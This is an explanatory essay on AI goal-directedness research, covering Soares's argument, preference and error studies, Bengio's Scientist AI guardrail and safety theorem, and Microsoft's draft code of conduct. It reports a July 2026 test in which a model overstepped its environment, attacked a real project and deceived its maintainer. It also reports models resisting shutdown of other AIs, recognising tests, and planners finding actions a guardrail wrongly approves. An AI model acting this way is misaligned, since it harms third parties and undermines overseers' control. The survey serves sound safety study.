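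Long projects in the real world keep running into surprises. To finish one, a system must keep returning to the same target when something goes wrong and find ways round whatever blocks it. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and he makes no claim about feelings or what goes on inside. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

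Soares adds that the target needn't be the one developers had in mind. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and they ended up wanting good meals and their friends' admiration. Pursuing these used to lead to descendants, but contraception has weakened that link. An AI could likewise come out of training with a mix of aims that only partly matched the intended one. If it had become very good at getting round obstacles, it would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle to get round.

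Several readers of *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* replied that the persistence could come from the scaffold. One expected most real-world agency to come from program code that prompts the model to plan, criticise the plan, carry it out, review the result and start again. The model would answer each prompt well without caring whether the project was finished. Another compared the model to an employee who thinks only about the current job while a manager keeps assigning the next one. A defender of Soares accepted that a system that wanted only what its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but said that it would still want something. Another reader held that models in a scaffold like AutoGPT do want things, and that wanting is a matter of degree.

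Everyone in this exchange could agree that the model and scaffold together behave as if they want to fix the booking website. They disagreed about whether the target is in the scaffold or in the network. A person can read, change or delete a sentence in the scaffold, but nobody can reliably do the same to a target in the network. The reply was strong in 2023, when scaffolds had to prompt models through almost every step. It is probably weaker now, because developers reward models for finishing long tasks, which trains persistence into the model itself. That persistence may still attach to whatever the prompt asks for, and Soares's argument gives no particular reason to expect otherwise, beyond the comparison with evolution.

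One of the doubters made a prediction to test the matter. He was 70% confident that by December 2025 AI could write novels that judges would like at least as much as an average bookshop novel. If it could, he was 85% confident that a system as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. But he and his opponents had no agreed measure of "tool-like", and one of them thought developing one would take many new scientific insights.

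A later review of the post, which recommended leaving it out of a collection of the year's best, lists ways Soares could be right without disaster following. An AI could want to finish a project but also want to act with integrity, and put integrity first whenever the two conflict, as people often do. Or developers could decline to build agents for long tasks, though the reviewer admits that economic pressures work against this. The lack of persistence that reassured safety researchers disappointed investors, so companies were always likely to try to fix it.

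*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some indirect support for Soares. It uses simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability to predict how well agents do on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench scores. But better models tend to be better at most things, so almost any test of ability would correlate with SWE-bench to some extent. A model can also be very adaptable in its work and still stop when told to.

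### How hard models try

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, including Rohin Shah, sought to measure goal-directedness separately from ability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A weak model that fully uses its capabilities can therefore score higher than a strong one that does not.

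In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing from up to five. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. The experimenters also test how accurately the model estimates heights when that is its only task, and use the result to calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build.

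Suppose two randomly chosen blocks make a tower 15 centimetres high on average. A model that fully used its measuring skill would be expected to reach 17, but this one reaches 16. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A score of 1 means the model used its ability fully, and 0 means it did no better than choosing at random.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others, with 30 runs for each number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and most models fell clearly short on some task. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and got 10.17 centimetres for one and 10.29 for another, a difference far smaller than the likely error. It wrote that it should probably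 measure again, but went ahead without doing so.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement didn't bring it up to its full ability.

These results come from March and April 2025, and the experimenters had to leave out reasoning models because they kept inventing the results of their actions. Reasoning models later became the main agents. The study also measures only how hard a model pursues the goal in its prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal, such as finishing quickly, that its company trained it to have. So a low score is good evidence that the model doesn't pursue every instruction relentlessly, but weak evidence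 that it has no goals.

### Preferences over outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals that nobody had put in the prompt. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

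They used the answers to estimate a utility for each outcome, with an average and a spread. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model would be expected to choose the first about 76% of the time. The more accurately these utilities predict a model's choices, the more its answers resemble those of an agent with a utility function.

The preferences of larger models fitted a utility function better. They also contained fewer cycles like that of Yudkowsky's diner, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models' preferences about gambles were also closer to expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility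 more than 60% of the time.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference when asked directly. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, much as Omohundro's chess robot judged a rewrite by its current goal. But their answers showed a strong preference against outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, which someone relying only on instrumental convergence wouldn't have predicted.

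Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have already emerged in language models. Their evidence for consistency is strong, but the danger would come from models acting on their preferences, and Shah showed in 2018 that a consistent system may do nothing to bring about what it ranks highest. Answering "A" to a question involves no effort or risk, so it is weak evidence that a model would act to bring A about. The consistency could also belong to a character that the model has learned from human writing. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that shared training text explains why the utilities of large models resemble one another, and they say their results don't show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

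The format also hides gaps in preferences, since the owner of Thornley's wedding album would have to pick "A" or "B" like everyone else.

### Consistent errors and random ones

A goal-directed agent with the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times each and split the error into two parts:

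error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers vary. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when all the mistakes are consistent, to 1, when none are.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software problems, and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. The pattern also appeared when they compared long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate, so it arose not only because harder questions take longer.

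Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

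Averaging several attempts reduces the variance. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. Averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to 0.03 and error-incoherence to about 23%. This works for quiz answers, but an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as sending an email.

Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing, which could produce very consistent errors.

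Critics objected to the inference more than to the measurements. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) points out that the measure ignores how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost perfectly "incoherent" despite being almost always right. A chess program that wins 999 games out of 1,000 and loses one through a random blunder would also count as incoherent, even though it clearly steers towards checkmate. The critique also notes that among the Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell as model size increased on four of the five groups of questions. One of the researchers replied that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

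Two further critiques concern the explanation of the results. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit a hypothesis that has nothing to do with the particular models, so they can't support conclusions about those models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but says that the single number combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

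The finding about length holds up against most of these objections, and it is useful to anyone who leaves an agent working overnight. It also counts against the idea that current models are persistent optimisers that rarely drift from their goals. But it can't show that more reliable models would lack goals, and companies are working hard to make agents more reliable. As Arghal and colleagues note, any test of behaviour can also miss a wrong goal when good behaviour happens to serve that goal.

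### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. It went beyond the test environment, tried to compromise a real software project, and used deception to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

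When the institute then replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Yet when the institute asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said it would be harmful. The model apparently understood that the attack was wrong and carried it out anyway, although some readers of West's post had expected in 2023 that such understanding would keep models from doing anything disastrous.

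This resembles Soares's picture, with a person as the obstacle. But a model that had learned to finish whatever task it was given could have behaved the same way without any hidden ambition, and switching off the safeguards removed much of what would normally restrain it. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays. They also wrote more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was better conduct and how much was better recognition of tests.

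### Agents that must accept shutdown

Yoshua Bengio responded to the rise of agents by proposing a powerful predictor without goals. Microsoft instead wants to keep agents and restrict how they may pursue their goals. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

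Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records by Monday and finds on Sunday night that it lacks permission to open one of the files. Soares's obstacle-remover would look for another way to open it. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent should report that it can't finish and leave the records where they are. If an employee stops it halfway, it should stay stopped, even if it has good reason to think the employee has made a mistake.

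This goes further than the off-switch game, in which the robot ignored an owner who erred too often. Under a firm rule, the agent would stop even when it is confident that the person is wrong. It would sometimes obey a bad order to stop, but that seems worth accepting as long as nobody can check whether its confidence is justified.

Getting a model to follow the rule is much harder than writing it down. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The model in the July incident could often identify what was wrong with an attack, so a model that can recite the code might still break it under pressure to finish a task. Training will make this more likely if developers reward only completed tasks. To teach the agent with the customer records to stop on Sunday night, developers would also have to reward it for stopping.

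## Scientist AI: a predictor without goals, from 2025

Yoshua Bengio thinks developers should stop rewarding the most capable part of an AI system for results. Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, won the Turing Award in 2018 and is the world's most cited living scientist. In February 2025, he and a dozen colleagues proposed an alternative, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. That June he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. In *Introducing LawZero*, he wrote that his research had long taken human intelligence, including its capacity for agency, as its model, and he questioned whether that was still wise.

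The name refers to an idealised scientist, who wants to know how the world works but has no stake in what happens in it. LawZero's *Research* page divides agency into affordances (the means to act), goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero wants to limit affordances and goal-directedness while maximising intelligence.

Bengio believes that current models pick up unintended goals in both main stages of their training. Learning to predict human text teaches them to imitate human drives, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for achieving goals. In an April 2026 interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, he mentioned models that disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. He found this hard to explain as a product of rewards, but it could come from imitating people, who often protect others like themselves. Janus had argued that a base model has no goals even when the characters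 it plays do, but Bengio wants a predictor that doesn't play characters at all.

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out the design in detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* and argued mathematically that training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous version.

### Separating what people said from what is true

A language model learns from text in which facts, jokes, lies and advertisements look much alike. LawZero would rewrite this text before training, a step it calls contextualisation. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems go into the dataset as facts. Everything else goes in as a record that somebody said it, with the source and date. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* contrasts "Newton has an apple" with "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666", which can be true even if Newton had no apple.

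The system then has to explain why people said what they said. For each claim in a record, training must include the claim's truth as a possible explanation, so the system has to assign a probability to the claim being true.

For example, suppose 200 posts on a health forum say that a herbal tea cures migraine. A base model continuing a thread titled "Does the tea work?" will probably write that it does, because people on that forum say so. A Scientist AI might start with a 5% probability that the tea works. The chance of the forum filling up with such posts might be perhaps 90% if the tea works, and still 60% if it doesn't, because the seller pays for posts and readers repeat one another. The posts would then raise the probability that the tea works only slightly, from 5% to 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6), or about 7%.

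This depends on the system learning what "the tea works" means as a fact about the world, even in fields such as politics and psychology, where it sees almost nothing but people's claims. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn this because one fact can explain many reports from different people, in different languages and at different times. They treat this as an assumption that still needs testing. They also give requirements for a contextualisation algorithm, but not the algorithm itself. Sorting most text should be easy, since nearly everything counts as something somebody said. The few records entered as facts are harder, because once the system has accepted a faulty measurement as true, it won't look for another explanation of it.

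### The Predictor and the Explainer

The central component is a neural network called the Predictor. It takes a statement y and some context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. For example, it might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

Its training target is the Bayesian posterior,

P<sub>n</sub>(y | x) = P<sub>0</sub>(y | x, D<sub>n</sub>)

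where D<sub>n</sub> is the contextualised dataset of n records and P<sub>0</sub> is the prior, a set of starting probabilities that favours theories with short descriptions. The tea calculation is a tiny example of a posterior. Nobody can compute P<sub>n</sub> exactly for questions about the whole world, so training minimises a measure of error, J(Q), that is zero only when the Predictor's answers all match P<sub>n</sub>.

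Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest because its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the network, not on the effects the answers would have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the data are sparse or the training is inadequate.

For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, generates statements that might bear on the answer. The Predictor assigns each one a probability, and the system averages over whether they are true. Suppose the question is whether a news report is true, and the Explainer generates the statement "the source is careful". If the Predictor assigns 70% to that statement, 90% to the report if the source is careful, and 50% to the report if the source is careless, the weighted average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. A consistent Predictor would also assign the report 78% when asked about it directly.

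In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven current language models are already consistent in this way, without any Scientist AI training. He gave them short sets of records, such as a source's past reports, and asked for the direct answer and each part of the average in separate conversations. He then measured the gap between the direct answer and the average in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and about 4.6 at 99%. A model that answered 85% directly, but whose parts gave an average of 78%, would have a gap of 0.47.

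GPT-6.1 Sol had an average gap of 0.08 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.12, both less than two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, averaged 0.37. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so a large gap is a useful warning even when nobody knows the right answer. Longer reasoning didn't make the models more consistent. Although GPT-6.1 Sol was consistent, its direct answers were off by 0.34 on average, about four times its average gap. On puzzles of this size, the best ordinary models have much of the consistency that LawZero wants to train for, but they still get answers wrong.

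A neural network might also contain knowledge that never appears in its answers. Getting it out is called "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The Explainer helps because its statements are in ordinary language and their probabilities feed into the final answer, so a made-up explanation has to fit the Predictor's other beliefs. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The safety case does not rule out hidden beliefs that the network can't put into sentences, and it relies on a separate argument that dangerous Predictors are rare.

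### Consequence invariance

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* shows how a reward for accuracy can become a reason to interfere, using the example of a footballer who wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He can forecast that his own team will lose and then play badly. A Predictor would have the same incentive if its developers rewarded it for forecasts that came true after release.

LawZero's remedy is consequence invariance, which means that nothing in training rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of what follows from using its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning for results in the world. It also rules out training on users' ratings, since a rating is an effect of the answer on a person. Nor can developers choose between two saved versions of the Predictor by checking which made better forecasts after release.

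Developers can still train the Predictor on questions *about* consequences, including the consequences of its own answers, as long as they score it against the fixed dataset. If they later observe what an answer led to, they can add that to the data for a future training run.

The formal definition uses relabellings σ that leave the past unchanged and rearrange future events while preserving their prior probabilities. The training objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such σ, where σQ is the Predictor Q with its answers relabelled to match. An objective that favoured one of two equally likely futures would fail this condition, because swapping them would change the score.

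Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where forecasting a move makes it more likely. The setup is initially symmetrical between up and down, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that pushes the number up at −3 must push it down equally hard at 3. It can't steer the number to 5 from every starting point, because that would require pushing up at both −3 and 3. It could steer the number to 0, because pushing up below 0 and down above it fits the symmetry. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether the Predictor's language can describe them, which Bengio and colleagues leave open.

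Consequence invariance is a property of how a Predictor was developed, so an inspector would find it hard to confirm by questioning the finished Predictor. For example, a company would violate consequence invariance if it trained ten versions correctly and then kept the one that sold best.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The Predictor only returns probabilities. A scaffold decides whether to release an answer and which answer to release.

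That choice matters when an answer affects what it predicts, as with the newspaper that wants to print a forecast about a shaky bank. The oracle that Byrnes proposed in 2019 had to ignore the effect of its own answers. The Predictor can take the effect into account, because the scaffold can ask how likely the bank is to fail *if* the newspaper prints a given number. The scaffold then looks for a forecast q that remains correct once people have read it:

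q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

The "do" means that the Predictor treats the release as an outside act that changes the future, not as evidence about the past. Without it, the Predictor might infer from a gloomy forecast that the bank was already in trouble.

Suppose depositors stay calm if the printed figure is 50% or less, and the bank then has a 5% chance of failing. If the figure is higher, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance of failure is 90%. Either 5% or 90% would therefore be a correct forecast once printed. Under the safety case, the scaffold has to choose between them by explicit rules that outsiders can audit. For example, if the rule is to choose the forecast with less predicted harm, the scaffold would print 5%.

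Sometimes no forecast is correct. Suppose a city will vaccinate everyone if the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%, which would cut the chance to 10%, and will otherwise do nothing, leaving the chance at 80%. Any forecast above 50% is then too high, and any other is too low. The most accurate forecast the scaffold could print is 50%, which is 30 points too low and would leave the city unvaccinated, so accuracy is a poor guide to what to print in such a case.

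*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes that the problem of several correct forecasts arises at the scaffold, while the Predictor always has a single target. This is an improvement on an oracle that chooses among the forecasts inside a neural network. But printing 5% helps to save the bank, so the scaffold still influences events in a small and visible way, and someone has to decide how it should choose.

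### The guardrail

The scaffold also uses the Predictor to check whether an answer is safe to release. Designers specify a harmful event, H, and the Predictor estimates the probability of H with and without the answer's release. The scaffold withholds the answer when releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold, α.

In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor answers 55%. Suppose the chance of a poisoning is 0.1% if the scaffold withholds this answer and 1% if the user sees it. The log-odds are ln(0.001 / 0.999) = −6.91 and ln(0.01 / 0.99) = −4.60, so releasing the answer raises them by about 2.3. If the threshold is 1, the scaffold withholds the answer.

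A threshold in log-odds can block a small increase in the probability of a rare harm while allowing a much larger increase when the harm is already likely. An answer that raised the chance of harm from 30% to 50% would raise the log-odds by only 0.85, so the scaffold would release it, even though it adds 20 percentage points of risk and the toxin answer adds less than one. Designers who found this unacceptable would need a lower threshold or a second rule.

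Small risks can also add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the increases accumulate, a 0.1% chance of harm grows to about 13%, even though no single answer comes near the threshold. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A<sub>safe</sub>, on the risk from the whole series of answers. They say that designers must check or assume that even a perfect Predictor would stay within it. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be false in a hospital that needs to know whether two drugs interact.

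### The safety bound

An imperfect Predictor could cause the guardrail to fail by underestimating harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A<sub>safe</sub>, compared with never answering. Their main result, Theorem 5.26, limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

To state it, they sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their error J, so that the Predictors in a band are about equally far from the target overall. At every step t of training, the theorem says,

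ν<sub>t</sub>(dangerous) ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>

The left side is the probability that the Predictor is dangerous at that step. R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million.

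The proof is short. The overall probability is an average over the bands, and no band's probability can exceed the product of the two numbers. The hard part is showing that the numbers are small, and nobody can calculate either of them directly. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers can't estimate R<sub>shell</sub> for the most accurate bands by generating networks and counting. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous Predictors. This could refute the claim that they are rare if it found many, but a search that found none wouldn't prove the claim.

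They expect a small C<sub>bad</sub> because of consequence invariance. If training never rewards the effects of answers, it can favour dangerous Predictors only when they happen to share some feature that it does reward. This argument is plausible, and it addresses Soares's worry about training for long tasks more directly than any rule of conduct does. It does not include an estimate of how strongly training might favour dangerous Predictors by accident.

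An appendix gives a weaker result for readers who doubt all this. As computation increases, the Predictor approaches P<sub>n</sub>, so if a guardrail based on P<sub>n</sub> is safe, the system becomes safe in the limit. This result doesn't establish how safe the system is when training stops.

### How rare are dangerous Predictors?

Bengio and colleagues argue that R<sub>shell</sub> is small because serious harm takes many mistakes that fit together. Their example is a Predictor used as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each user as safe, a total of 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

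This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are independent. If instead one misconception, such as a belief that flattery never hurts anyone, causes all 10,000 errors, and 1% of the Predictors in the band have it, then each error still has a probability of 1%, but so does the full set of 10,000. If the errors come from five independent misconceptions, each held by 1% of Predictors and each causing 2,000 of the errors, the probability of the full set is 0.01<sup>5</sup>, or one in ten billion. The probability depends on the number of separate causes and hardly at all on the number of messages.

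Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also accept, in an appendix, that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors lie in directions where a network can vary a lot without raising its overall error. Their main reply is that a broad misconception puts a Predictor in a band with higher error, and training moves away from that band.

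This works if training includes enough questions about the subject. The safety case requires safety questions to make up a non-negligible share of the training, but that category is broad. If only one training question in a million concerns slow manipulation by flattery, a Predictor that gets all of those questions wrong is penalized very little. Neural networks are useful because they apply what they learn to many cases, and they presumably do the same with mistakes. Potash's results give a slight hint of this. The models' inconsistencies mostly varied from item to item, but on one type of question Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were on average 0.32 log-odds lower than its own reasoning implied. For a real Predictor, a calculation with a handful of misconceptions seems more realistic than one with 10,000 independent errors. The resulting probability might still be small, but it would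 no longer be guaranteed to be negligible regardless of what else went wrong.

### Risks outside the bound

The theorem measures harm by the posterior P<sub>n</sub>, not by what would really happen. If the data contain no hint that a new chemical is poisonous, a Predictor whose answers lead people to drink it doesn't count as dangerous. The argument also doesn't cover isolated honest mistakes (even fatal ones), questions that users craft to fool the Predictor, or interactions among several Predictors. LawZero does expect some familiar tricks to fail. For example, the instruction "ignore all previous instructions" would reach the Predictor only as a record that somebody wrote those words.

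The theorem also takes H, the definition of harm, as given. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They don't need one that good, because the Predictor doesn't search for loopholes in it, although an agent whose actions the guardrail checks might search for them.

The proposal's largest omission is deliberate misuse. An honest Predictor would be valuable to a dictator, who could remove the guardrail. Bengio told Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group is more likely to use AI to seize power than people are to lose control of AI by accident, partly because of his own progress on preventing loss of control. He called for international agreements to deal with the risk of a power grab.

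*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes a more general complaint about arguments of this kind, directed at an earlier theorem of Bengio's from 2025. That theorem holds only if the true theory of the world is among those the system considers. Checking this for a system that can be asked about anything is about as hard as checking that the system is safe. The 2026 theorem doesn't need the condition because it measures harm by P<sub>n</sub>, but for the same reason it doesn't cover hazards that P<sub>n</sub> misses. The paper's other objection still applies fully, because whether the Predictor remains only a predictor depends on what people connect it to, and no theorem about training can control that. Tallinn raised the same problem about Karnofsky's tool in 2011.

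### Can a system that doesn't act do science?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the proposal would repeat the failures of earlier ones. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might list steps that include building an agent to do it. Armstrong had given the same warning about tools. The Predictor only evaluates statements, so something else would have to propose the steps, and the guardrail could withhold a plan that it flagged as dangerous. But people who badly want the cure may carry out a plan whose danger neither they nor the Predictor can detect.

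The essay's stronger objection is that a system that can't experiment will always lag behind rivals that can in learning about causes. Ice cream sales and drownings rise together because both depend on the weather, but the figures alone can't show whether banning ice cream would prevent drownings. To find out, someone must either make assumptions about causes or run an experiment. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing causes another. The author answered that a system relying on these would be indexing human knowledge rather than doing science.

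Bengio and colleagues reply that the wider system can search databases, run simulations and use tools, while the scaffold or people control each action. The dataset can also include the results of experiments. This answers the objection in principle, because the Predictor can learn from the record of an intervention, such as a randomised drug trial, no matter who carried it out. In practice, choosing the next experiment is a large part of science, and as Gwern argued, a system that makes this choice itself learns much faster. The scaffold can choose well by asking the Predictor which test would be most informative, but the combined system then has much of the ability that made agents attractive, and the safety bound doesn't cover that system.

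### Time and money

Even a sound design might arrive too late to matter. The Canadian magazine Be Giant reported in November 2026, in *How to keep AI in check?*, that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. By then the leading companies' agents will have improved several more times. One of LawZero's published experiments showed that Llama, Olmo and Qwen models can detect and locate disturbances to their own internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. This is relevant to whether models can tell when they are in training, but it doesn't test a Predictor. Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing language model on contextualised data as an early trial. They plan to train the final version from scratch so that it doesn't inherit habits of imitation.

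Building a Predictor from scratch on the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists according to Wiblin, or $40 million according to Be Giant, and hoped to raise hundreds of millions with government support.

Bengio replied that LawZero could reuse most of what the companies had built, including their network designs, training techniques and raw text. Only the format of the data and the training objective would have to change. He thought the result might be more capable than today's models as well as more honest. Wiblin was sceptical, because companies would already be investing heavily in a method that gave them better products. Bengio said that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that the companies were too absorbed in competing with one another to try a different approach. That was a fair answer in April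 2026, but it becomes weaker the longer the safety case is public without a large company taking it up.

He also answers that nobody has a better plan. He considers even a 1% chance of catastrophe unacceptable, and describes the companies' efforts to patch their models as a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse is growing. These are good reasons to fund the research, but they don't make it likely to finish in time.

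The guardrail could be useful sooner. Before an existing agent took an action such as deleting a database, the Predictor would estimate the probability of serious harm, and the system would block the action if the probability was too high. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends Scientist AI in this role, as one layer alongside independent checks and operational controls. A guardrail doesn't need to do the agent's job, so it might be cheaper than a full rival to the leading models. But Bengio warns that an agent much more intelligent than its guardrail could find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. A cheap guardrail would therefore be less reliable for more intelligent agents, which are also the ones that most need a guardrail.

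### From predictor to agent

In 2025 Bengio presented Scientist AI mainly as an alternative to agents. By April 2026 he regretted that emphasis, because companies and their customers want agents, and he had begun to design an agent based on the Predictor.

For each possible action, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability that the action will achieve the user's goal without violating a safety goal, and it favors actions with higher probabilities. Suppose a user wants to move a company's records by Monday. Copying them overnight might have a 90% chance of finishing on time and safely, while switching off the access checks to save time might have only a 40% chance, because the records could leak. The agent would therefore copy them overnight. This is close to the planner that Karnofsky described to Tallinn, except that the agent also carries out the plan.

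The resulting system is a goal-directed agent. LawZero still hopes to have people write the goals down where others can read them, and to keep the Predictor that judges the actions free of further goals.

Bengio recognises that searching for high-scoring actions creates a new danger. If a planner considers 10,000 harmful actions and the Predictor wrongly approves one in a thousand, about ten will look safe. A planner rewarded for finding actions that pass will tend to find those ten, much as users find prompts that get round a chatbot's rules. A planner that is good at searching can do this without any wish to deceive.

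Bengio's proposed defence is for the Predictor to report its confidence in each estimate, so that the system can reject actions with unreliable estimates. This should catch actions unlike anything in the training data, but it won't catch confident errors, such as a prediction that flattery never hurts anyone. He also says that similar mathematics can guarantee the safety of an agent trained in a suitable way. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case in July, described agentic extensions as current research and said that the case didn't cover larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. The same mathematics may not carry over easily to agents, because the original argument relied on training that never searches for answers with particular effects, whereas an agent has to search for actions with particular effects.

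## Utopian proposals for a future with AI

LawZero's safety case explains what a Predictor would do, but not how people would live once they had one. Utopian writers usually describe lives worth living, or rules that would let people find such lives. They often leave others to work out how to design the AI and how to reach the future they describe.

### Extrapolated volition and Fun Theory

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligent AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV). The proposal builds on the fact that what someone asks for can differ from what she would want if she knew more. A hiker who asks the way to a bridge, for example, doesn't want to go there if the bridge has collapsed. Yudkowsky extended this idea from facts to values, and from one person to everybody. The AI would work out what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought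 faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if they had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes agreed.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was designed to be cautious. The AI would need strong agreement to act, but much less agreement to hold back from something people would predictably regret. It might cure malaria, for instance, because hardly anyone would object on reflection, but leave the need for sleep alone if a third of humanity treasured dreaming. If it found no agreement, it was supposed to stop in a way that everyone could see. A "Last Judge" could also review the result and veto it. CEV was only a first step, since the AI would then hand over to whatever arrangement the extrapolated humanity preferred.

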